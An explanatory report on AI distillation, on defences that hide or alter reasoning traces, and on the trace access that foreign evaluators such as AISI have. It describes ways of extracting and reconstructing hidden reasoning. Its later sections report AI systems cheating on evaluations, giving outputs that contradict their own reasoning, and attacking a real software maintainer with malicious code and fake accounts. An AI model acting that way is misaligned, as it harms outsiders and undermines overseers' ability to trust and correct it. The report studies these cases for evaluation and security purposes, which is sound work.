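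The NSA, CISA and FBI likewise call distillation legitimate and useful. The dispute is about using false accounts to get access, breaking the developer's terms and extracting reasoning that the developer has tried to hide. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, separates distillation from these practices in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Lambert accepts that some Chinese laboratories are jailbreaking American services to get more out of them, and thinks it is important to stop them. But he fears that the phrase "distillation attack" will discredit a method that academic researchers and ordinary businesses depend on.

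Sources also disagree about how much the copying has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic is close to Washington's view, arguing that the rapid progress of the companies it accuses depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and cites the copying in support.

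Some American analysts worry that the gains from distillation will accumulate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distill, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions.

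The published quantities aren't enough to determine what effect the copied material had. A billion tokens would hold about 160,000 traces of R1's average length, but the agencies' "billions of tokens" include every kind of output. Measuring the effect would require training the same large model with and without the copied material, which only the accused companies can do.

### How strong is the evidence?

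There is fairly strong evidence that people linked to these companies used American models in bulk, against the developers' rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported extraction campaigns, and OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek. Anthropic explained how it identified the companies and cited other firms that had seen the same activity. But it has not released the account records, so outsiders have to trust its description of them.

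The government's advisory adds less independent support than its three signatories might suggest, because it repeats details that Anthropic published in February, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for imagined reasoning. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but a reader can't tell which statements rest on it. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general, but contain no instruction to distill American models.

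The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

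These papers are public, so there is no doubt that Chinese researchers have trained models on the outputs of American models. But the researchers described their work openly, and Reuters mentions answers and other generated material rather than hidden traces. In a third paper, from February 2026, researchers used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and those plans are also ordinary output.

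The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 as a deliberate effort to distill step-by-step reasoning from the world's leading models, and reports that some researchers worked on ways to avoid detection. Many of the researchers belong to the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Research on distilling reasoning does not by itself imply that anyone took hidden traces from American models, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models whose reasoning anyone can save.

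A finished model's behaviour might also reveal copying. In August 2026, an exploratory test found that Kimi K3's style shifts towards Claude's when the model starts from a fragment of Claude's reasoning. This fits the accusation against Moonshot but doesn't prove it, because Claude's writing is widespread online and a model may continue in the style of whatever text it receives.

There is much less public evidence about distillation from hidden traces. Google reported an attempt that it says it stopped. Anthropic reported that Moonshot tried to reconstruct traces, but not how well it succeeded. OpenAI reported that operators had found a way to extract protected reasoning, and inferred why they wanted it. Nobody has publicly shown that a particular Chinese model was trained on a particular set of hidden traces from an American model.

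### Has an evaluator ever been the source?

The published reports describe access to American models through fraudulent accounts, resellers, cloud services, and premium subscriptions that employees share. None describes an evaluator passing on transcripts or having them stolen.

Anthropic says it has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers most often exploited these to set up fraudulent accounts. This suggests that some copiers posed as researchers. That is different from a real evaluator leaking traces, but it means a developer can't rely on an applicant's stated research purpose when deciding whom to trust with them.

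The lack of a reported leak from an evaluator is only mildly reassuring. Developers found the known campaigns by watching their own traffic, which might not show such a leak. The evaluator would run its tests as agreed and save the transcripts. An employee could later copy the files, or an intruder could take them from the evaluator's computers, without leaving any trace in the developer's records.

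Few evaluators have received raw traces from the leading American developers, so there have been few chances for a leak. Those evaluators also received much less material than copiers allegedly collected. METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered a few hundred runs, whereas DeepSeek allegedly had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. Inspectors from a rival state have no track record of handling such traces.

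Defences against copying may also hinder evaluators. An evaluator who opens a new account, uses it at full capacity from the first day and sends the same narrow set of questions hundreds of times looks a lot like someone trying to copy the model. If the developer responds with shallower reasoning without saying so, the evaluator will underestimate the model. The agencies' exception for evaluators helps only those the developer knows about. A foreign institute that tests through an ordinary account to avoid special treatment would get no warning.

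Stronger defences could also make evaluators more attractive to copiers. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. If ordinary accounts become a poor source of data, copiers have more reason to target the raw traces on an evaluator's computers.

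## Does hiding or summarising reasoning prevent distillation?

Hiding a model's reasoning stops the simplest kind of copying, where a competitor trains a student model directly on the text the model returns. It is much less effective against a competitor that processes the text first. In one experiment, a student learned about as much from reasoning that another model had reconstructed as from the real traces of an open model. Developers can also alter their traces so that students learn little from them, but most such changes damage evidence that an evaluator needs.

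### Training directly on answers and summaries

The earlier experiments with R1 support hiding reasoning, since students learned far more from its traces than from its answers or summaries. The contrast is sharper with a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen and Llama students on its answers and summaries for about 10,000 questions. Training on the answers alone lowered Qwen's MATH500 score slightly, from 71.2% to 68.4%, but cut Llama's from 42.1% to 13.0% and Qwen's programming score from 28.9% to 0.8%.

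Adding the summaries made Qwen much worse, and it scored 19.8% on MATH500 and 1.6% on JEEBench. A sample summary in the paper describes a plan to compute one vector, then another, and then "solve the resulting equations", but contains no working. A student that imitates such text probably learns to describe steps instead of carrying them out, which could explain the low scores. A competitor that copied GPT-5.4 mini this way would have ended up with a worse model than it started with.

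### Reconstructing the reasoning

A question, an answer and a summary together give strong hints about the missing steps, and researchers can train a language model to fill them in with plausible reasoning. That reasoning only has to lead sensibly from the question to the answer, not match what the closed model wrote. Zhang and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 mini, using R1's public traces as examples of reasoning for their model to learn from.

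| Qwen's training material | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with reconstructed reasoning | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 |

The reconstructed reasoning was clearly better training material than the answers or summaries. But Qwen did just as well on JEEBench, and nearly as well on MATH500, when trained on R1's own traces, which anyone can download. Llama did better on both tests with R1's traces. R1 is also about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench, compared with 91.4% and 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from R1, and it is unclear how much the students learned from OpenAI's model.

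Zhang and colleagues also tried a much weaker source of example reasoning, the 1.5B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Qwen then scored 73.2% on MATH500 and 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 63.2% and 19.7% after training on the small model's own traces. GPT-5.4 mini's output must therefore have contributed something. But the scores were only 2.0 and 3.3 points higher than the untrained Qwen's, so the large gains depended on R1.

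Cost is not an obstacle at this scale, since the 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173. Qwen's MATH500 score kept rising as the researchers increased the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000.

Hiding traces can also fail outright. Researchers reported in August 2026 that they could recover hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026). A security company quoted in its comments said the original attacks stopped working after the researchers disclosed them.

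### What happens when the copier keeps training

Most studies of distillation test the student right after it has learned from the teacher. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious competitor would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

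This extra training made summaries much more useful to a copier. The researchers reconstructed reasoning from an open teacher's summaries and answers, then trained a 3B Llama student on it. At first, this student did worse than one trained on the teacher's full traces, but after reinforcement learning the two did almost equally well on the harder mathematics tests. Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, two closed models whose real traces the researchers had obtained for comparison. They had no real traces for Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, so they could only infer that it was equally exposed.

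Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes the student solve them reliably. Reconstructed reasoning therefore only has to be good enough for the student to get a hard problem right occasionally.

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to rebuild approximate reasoning. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which covers only mathematics and student models of up to 3 billion weights. They also did not test the companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons.

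### Antidistillation sampling

A developer could instead use antidistillation, which means showing a full trace but changing it so that it remains useful to readers and trains a student model poorly. The best-known method, from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), influences which tokens the teacher model generates.

The developer doesn't know what student a copier will use, so it tests each token on a small stand-in, the proxy student. It first calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its loss on some task, such as mathematics. For each token v that the teacher might write next, it then calculates

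Δ(v) = [log p(v; w + εg) − log p(v; w)] / ε

where w stands for the proxy's weights, p is the probability that the proxy gives the token, and ε is a very small number. Δ(v) is positive if making the proxy slightly worse at the task would also make it more likely to write v. Because of a symmetry in the mathematics, Δ(v) also approximates how much the proxy would be harmed by training on v. The developer needs only two versions of the proxy, the original and the slightly worsened one, to calculate this for every token in the vocabulary at once.

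The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp[log p_teacher(v) / τ + λΔ(v)]

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "hence" 40%, τ is 1, and λΔ is −0.2 for "so" and 0.5 for "hence". The new weights are 0.6 × e^−0.2 = 0.49 and 0.4 × e^0.5 = 0.66, so the teacher now writes "hence" 57% of the time. A reader wouldn't notice one such change, but a trace contains thousands of tokens.

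Savani and colleagues protected a 7B teacher and trained a 3B Llama student on its traces. The teacher still scored 70% on school mathematics problems when the student scored worse than it had before training. Simply making the teacher's choices more random did the same harm to the student only when the teacher's accuracy dropped to 20%. But Hartman and colleagues measured the same teacher at 88.9% on these problems without any defence, so even a drop to 70% is a heavy loss that few customers would accept.

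### Retraining the teacher or editing its traces

DOGe, a method from Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, builds the defence into the teacher. It retrains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into token probabilities. In effect, the training minimises

ordinary loss − λ × divergence between the teacher and the proxy student

so the teacher learns to stay accurate while writing text that the proxy finds hard to predict. The divergence counts only for reasoning tokens, which protects the final answer. The balance is delicate, and raising λ to about three times its default value brought both teacher and student close to zero.

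Hartman and colleagues object that retraining on a narrow set of problems can make a model forget other skills. The original results are also hard to interpret because Li, Tan and colleagues describe their comparison student in one place as untrained and in another as trained on the undefended teacher.

PART, by Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, leaves the teacher alone and rewrites each finished trace. It first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". When a student trains on a token, the squared size of the correction to its output scores is

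Σ p(v)² + 1 − 2p(y)

where y is the token the teacher wrote, p is the student's probability and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The correction is close to zero when the student already expects y and large when it doesn't. Students find self-talk hard to predict, so it has a large influence on training even though it contains little mathematics.

PART then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the working that supports it. People can follow a theorem stated before its proof, but a student model trained on such text has to predict the conclusion before writing the working. In the divisor problem, it would have to produce "they share 3 and 7" before factoring either number.

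With PART, a 32B student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.2% to 46.9%. Other researchers measured 17% to 27% for a model of the same size and family without this training, so most of the benefit of distillation probably survived. Extra data didn't make up for the loss. A 7B student averaged 43.6% over four tests after training on 114,000 rewritten traces, compared with 49.9% after training on only 17,000 originals.

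Hartman and colleagues' method deletes influential sentences instead of rewording them. It removes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrite traces after the teacher has produced them (*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, 2026). They found that antidistillation sampling and DOGe both lowered the teacher's accuracy on tests of general knowledge.

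The newest approach alters only the responses of users whom the developer suspects of copying. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), Ngo and Chattopadhyay steer the teacher's internal activity so that it responds in one of four styles. In one style, the teacher digresses into an irrelevant problem, and in another it makes a mistake and then corrects it. The style changes between requests, so a copier can't easily learn to recognise it.

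| Method | Effect on students | Effect on the teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Below the untrained student at strong settings | About 70%, against 89% undefended |
| DOGe | 8 to 39 points lower | From 2.4 points lower to 2.1 points higher |
| PART | 6 to 12 points lower on average | None |
| Deleting key sentences | Lower as deletions increase | None |
| Rewriting by Ma and colleagues | Near random guessing on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test | Up by as much as 34.7% on the same test |
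| Changing style for suspects | Consistently lower | Largely preserved |

These results come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. PART's developers tested it on student models of up to 32B parameters, but the other experiments with published student sizes used models of 3B or less.

### How well do the defences hold up?

A copier can respond to a defence, but most of the original studies assumed it wouldn't. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies how many queries the copier can make, how many different questions the copier has, and what the developer's service lets the copier do.

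The test targeted a defence called antidistillation sampling, using its original teacher and student models. Simple cleaning of the collected text restored much of the student's lost accuracy. With about twice as many queries, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest of the five settings tested. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so ordinary customers would also have to repeat questions, and a developer couldn't block repetition without hurting them.

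Javaheri and colleagues reached a similar result by continuing the student's training with reinforcement learning. They used three levels of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After the extra training, students taught with the two weaker levels did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered traces. Students taught with the strongest level still did worse, but that level also left the teacher close to useless.

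Libon and colleagues warn that policymakers and outside auditors may rely on a defence that has passed only an easy test. The warning also applies to a developer that lets a foreign institute keep altered traces because it believes they would be harmless if leaked.

### What the defences cost an evaluator

Hiding or summarising the reasoning trace may hinder an evaluator more than it hinders a well-equipped copier. The evaluator needs to know what the model under test actually wrote. A copier can fill in missing reasoning with an invented version, because any sensible route to the answer can help train a student model.

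Researchers have found signs of misbehaviour, undesirable goals and faulty tests in raw reasoning, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and a summary may leave these out. How much this matters probably depends on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which the reader's ability, and whether the reader could see the question, substantially changed how useful summaries and traces were for predicting whether an answer was correct. Predicting correctness is easier than detecting sandbagging.

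Rewording keeps more of the logic but can remove signs of what the model noticed. In the divisor trace, the model writes that 119 is prime and then "Wait, no, 119 = 7 × 17." PART might keep both claims about 119 but drop the "Wait, no" that shows the model correcting itself. PART also avoids the first person, so a remark such as "I think this is a test" might become an impersonal statement or disappear.

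Ding and colleagues checked that PART preserves information. The rewritten traces scored 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.89 for summaries, and most respondents across 31 questionnaires found them about as informative as the originals. But a 6,000-token trace could lose its only sentence about the model being tested and still get almost the same similarity score.

Deleting key sentences is worse for an evaluator because the method removes expressions of doubt first. In Hartman and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, an AI judge's rating of the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness fell from 4.62 to 4.34 when they removed up to five sentences, and to 2.56 when they removed up to 30. The teacher's accuracy stayed at 54.7% throughout. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether a defended model is still useful, as *Conflict-Aware Logit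 Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues.

Other methods add misleading evidence. One teacher trace published by Savani and colleagues, for a problem about a painter's monthly sales, contains strings of nonsense and the sentence "I'm not designed to help with painting charges", followed by the correct answer. An evaluator might record this as a refusal or as confusion, although the defence caused it. DOGe's more successful traces contain extra words of doubt and redundant checks, which an evaluator might mistake for real hesitation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method deliberately creates false starts, so an evaluator mistaken for a copier would study mistakes that other users never see.

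Some developers may already use similar tricks. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's service could silently add made-up tools to the model's instructions. An evaluator who tested an agent through Claude Code might then see it reason about tools that don't exist.

For an evaluator, it matters whether the defence acts during the reasoning or afterwards. PART and sentence deletion edit a finished trace, so the developer still has the original and can give it to an evaluator. Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and changes of style alter the reasoning as the model produces it, so there is no unaltered original and the evaluator is in effect testing a different model. The developer would have to switch these methods off for the evaluation. Ma and colleagues' rewriting also improves accuracy, and an evaluator who credited the model with that improvement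 would overestimate its ability.

None of these antidistillation studies measured whether a reviewer could still detect cheating, sandbagging or evaluation awareness in the altered traces. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving the same reviewers original and altered traces from runs with known misbehaviour, much as METR compared reviewers with and without access to the reasoning.

### How much risk does a raw trace add?

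A competitor already has other sources of training material, so the added risk from showing it raw traces depends on how much they would improve its student model. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on R1 allow a rough estimate of that improvement. The researchers treated R1 as a closed model, reconstructed its reasoning, and compared the reconstructions with the real traces. The reconstructions in the table used example reasoning from the weak 1.5B model. All figures are percentages.

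| Student's training material | MATH500: Qwen | MATH500: Llama | JEEBench: Qwen | JEEBench: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reconstructed from R1's answers | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning reconstructed from R1's answers and summaries | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| R1's real traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Averaged over the four columns, training on real traces gave scores about 10 points higher than training on reconstructions from answers alone, and about four points higher than training on reconstructions that also used summaries. A developer that publishes summaries therefore already gives competitors more than half of the advantage. The estimate may understate the value of real traces, because DeepSeek made the 1.5B helper model from R1's own output, and a real competitor might not have a helper so similar to its target. But reinforcement learning could shrink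 the difference.

Open models reduce the added risk further, because a competitor can already download more than a million traces for ordinary mathematics and programming, and a few thousand more from an evaluator would add little. If the closed model is no better than the open ones, as with GPT-5.4 mini and R1, its traces may add nothing.

That argument is weaker for the problems that evaluators care about most. When a closed model can do something that no open model can, there are no equivalent public traces, and in dangerous subjects there may be no public answers either. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's safeguards, which prevent Claude Fable 5 from answering questions about cyberattacks, stopped a rival from copying its skills in that area. An evaluator testing those skills would need the safeguards off, so its transcripts would contain answers and reasoning that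 an ordinary account can't obtain.

Reconstruction may also work less well on long tasks. A mathematics answer usually comes with a derivation, but an agent's final report on hours of work may omit most of its decisions. Javaheri and colleagues expect reconstruction to extend to agents, whose intermediate messages also reveal a good deal, but they did not test this. The operators who sought hidden reasoning from OpenAI and Google evidently expected it to be more useful than the summaries they could easily get.

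The added risk from a raw trace is therefore probably small for routine tests, but it could be substantial for tests at the limit of what the best closed models can do. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle the second case. It would compare two identical student models, both large and already capable, with one trained on a leading model's real traces and the other on the best available substitutes.

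## What reasoning do foreign evaluators see today?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) now reads raw reasoning traces from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. EU regulators can demand broad access, but their first formal requests, in August 2026, were only for information. Chinese evaluators of closed American models see what ordinary customers see, which is at most a summary of the reasoning, and Anthropic does not sell to customers in China. American and British evaluators can download the leading Chinese models and read everything the models write.

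### AISI and the American developers

AISI tests American models by agreement with their developers, so its access has varied by company, model and date.

| Tests reported | Models | Reasoning AISI could read |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 | Full traces |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 | None |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Less than full traces |
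| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview | Raw traces |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, five Claude models | Full traces |

In the 2025 tests, the evaluators had reasoning traces from one company but not another. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports how often models acting as a research assistant at an AI company mentioned that they might be in a test. When the models could reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 36.3% of cases and the early version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning and it wrote little other text while using tools, so this result is almost no evidence of whether it suspected a test.

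Traces also let the institute compare a model's reasoning with the output it gives the user. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading in light of its own reasoning.

By July 2026, OpenAI was sharing raw traces from some models but not others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined whether models reason about cheating before they do it, but excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because AISI lacked full access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI could quote raw passages in which the model considered whether an action would be cheating. After such reasoning, models sometimes refrained and sometimes went ahead.

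Access did not make cheating easy to find, however, because models often cheated without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much it writes before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. The institute's automated reviewer therefore looks at actions as well as reasoning, and staff check transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result.

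### What traces added after the July 2026 incident

The most detailed example of a foreign evaluator using American traces followed an accident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which it can do as a "trusted testing partner". In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

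In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so investigators wanted to know whether it had really believed they were part of the exercise.

At least some of the reasoning AISI first had access to was a summary. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning at one point appeared to refuse to continue. It wrote that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, account compromise or evading security measures, and the summary later resumed. An evaluator who depends on summaries can therefore miss part of the reasoning if the summarising model refuses to summarise it.

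For the follow-up investigation, AISI had full traces from eight models. Under its agreement with Anthropic, a few researchers at each organisation could analyse unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

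The researchers first replayed the attack with a simulated internet. They edited the notes Mythos 5 carried over from its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it simply resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

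They then built 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. An evaluator could have calculated these rates from the models' actions alone, but the traces changed what the rates meant.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same score for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 stopped before attacking, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 looks safer, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its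 reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it is hard to say what its 32% implies about behaviour on the real internet.

The traces also had large gaps. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, but the difference is a reason not to treat a trace that mentions no suspicion as proof that the model had none.

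Reasoning can also mislead a reader by making bad behaviour look acceptable. Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and those reasons always let it continue. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning seemed to justify its actions.

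Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless call analysing the traces "crucial" to understanding the incident. They suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured completing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this. Raw traces gave a foreign institute good evidence of what the model did and some evidence of why, but not of how it came to behave that way.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) could lose access to unreleased models if the US government renews its dropped request that developers withhold them. The traces may also become less useful. In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in its pre-release tests.

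### What the EU can demand

The EU has put its access into law. The AI Office's powers under Article 92 of the AI Act should cover raw traces, although the rules do not mention traces by name.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly mentions chains of thought. The voluntary code, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter commits them to give independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including both versions' chains of thought where available. Developers can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights.

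This promise is stronger on paper than anything AISI has published about its own agreements, but the developer keeps a good deal of control. It chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and it can skip the step for a model it can show to be as safe as one already assessed. The commitment also concerns monitoring after a model's release, so it would not by itself give anyone the traces of an unreleased model. Because the code is voluntary, an evaluator that a developer turns away has no right to the traces.

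The chapter bars the developer from training on the evaluator's questions, or on the model's responses to them, without permission. This rule keeps the test from becoming useless. A developer worried about distillation would need separate terms to stop the evaluator from training on the same responses.

### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

Western evaluators don't need such terms for a model whose weights they can download. In July 2026, AISI reported that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Also in July 2026, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models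 in cyber capability.

An evaluator who has the weights can also change the model's standing instructions, or alter a sentence in a trace and see how the model continues from there. The developer can't tell what the evaluator is testing and can't weaken the model for the evaluation.

This openness covers only what a company releases. DeepSeek said in its technical report on V4 that the model trailed the state of the art by roughly three to six months (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). If DeepSeek had a stronger model that it used only internally, neither AISI nor CAISI could read that model's reasoning without DeepSeek's permission.

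A Chinese evaluator who wants to test a closed American model has none of these options. To test Claude, they would need an arrangement with Anthropic or access through a reseller, which is how the companies accused of distillation used Claude.

Chinese organisations evaluate American models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested American and Chinese models side by side for several dangers, including strategic deception. The laboratory had written the underlying framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Unequal access can distort comparisons of deception, because an evaluator can check a Chinese open model's answers against its full reasoning but must judge a closed American model from its answers and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. If the Chinese model appears more deceptive, this may be because the evaluator could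 see more of its reasoning, just as AISI's zero for GPT-5 reflected what the institute could not see.

The imbalance also leaves China with little to offer in an exchange of traces, because American evaluators already have the traces of China's published models. An exchange would become more attractive to the US government if it covered unreleased models, or if the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

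### How would an evaluator know where a trace came from?

Suppose two rival states did agree to exchange evidence, and a developer sent the other side's evaluators 1,000 traces from its best model. The evaluators would receive plain text, and they couldn't confirm from the text alone that the declared model had written it or that nobody had edited it.

A developer that wanted its model to look weak could substitute a smaller one or give the real one hidden instructions to do badly. It could delete sentences from the traces, such as those that mention being tested. It could also run every task 20 times and send only the failures, which would be a misleading sample even though each trace was genuine.

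Allied evaluators face a mild form of this problem. AISI and METR choose their own questions, but when they test a closed model through an API, they have to trust that the replies come from the model named in the agreement. They have some reason to trust the developer, because they have a relationship with it and its reputation would suffer if it were caught substituting another model. Evaluators from a rival country would have less reason to trust it.

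An evaluator with the weights can check a trace for edits by feeding it back into the model and calculating the probability the model gives each token. If the model typically gives its own tokens a probability of around 60%, a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A sentence of the same length that somebody else inserted might average 1% per token, which gives 1 in 10⁴⁰. Deletions are harder to detect because every remaining token is genuine, and only those just after the cut may have unusually low probabilities. Evaluators can't run this check on a closed model because they don't have its weights.

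The evaluator can instead ask to rerun the prompts. A model usually writes something different each time, so the evaluator has to compare rates rather than exact wording. Suppose the submitted traces show the model solving 40% of the tasks, but when the evaluator picks 50 of those tasks at random and watches the developer rerun them, the model solves 30. If the model's true success rate were 40%, the chance of 30 or more successes would be about 0.3%, so the evaluator would have good reason to suspect the original traces. It could compare other rates the same way, such as how often the model mentions being in a test.

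Rerunning exposes edited or selected traces, but it doesn't catch a developer that uses the same weakened model both times. For a model already on sale, the evaluator could check for this by secretly sending some of the questions through ordinary customer accounts. If the commercial version did better than the one under inspection, the developer would have to explain why. This doesn't work for unreleased models, or for dangerous questions the commercial version refuses to answer.

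Attested hardware could give stronger proof. Some AI chips can use a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a statement of what software they are running. Before the test, the developer would give the evaluator a hash of the model's weights (a short code that changes if any weight changes). The chip would confirm that it had loaded weights with that hash, and the program running on it would sign each trace as it came out. If anyone altered a word afterwards, the signature would no longer match.

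The evaluator would still have to inspect the program for hidden instructions and count the signed runs to make sure it received all of them. It would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese inspectors might doubt a signature from an American chip, and American inspectors might doubt one from a Huawei chip. The signature would show only that a particular model wrote the trace. To establish that the developer had no better model elsewhere, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as records of how the developer had used its computing power.

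### American policy on distillation and disclosure

In 2026 the US government began to treat distillation as a threat to national security. According to Uren, the administration promised in a White House memo of 23 April to share information about distillation campaigns, help companies coordinate against them, help develop best practices for detecting and stopping them, and explore ways to hold those responsible to account. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. The September advisory from three security agencies followed.

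Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks these steps are reasonable but won't stop Chinese companies, because the technology is too valuable to them. Uren also thinks the memo left out America's most effective tool, export controls on chips, perhaps because President Trump was about to meet President Xi. Neither argument is about evaluators, but an administration that describes model outputs as stolen property is unlikely to welcome a proposal to send a Chinese institute the raw reasoning behind them.

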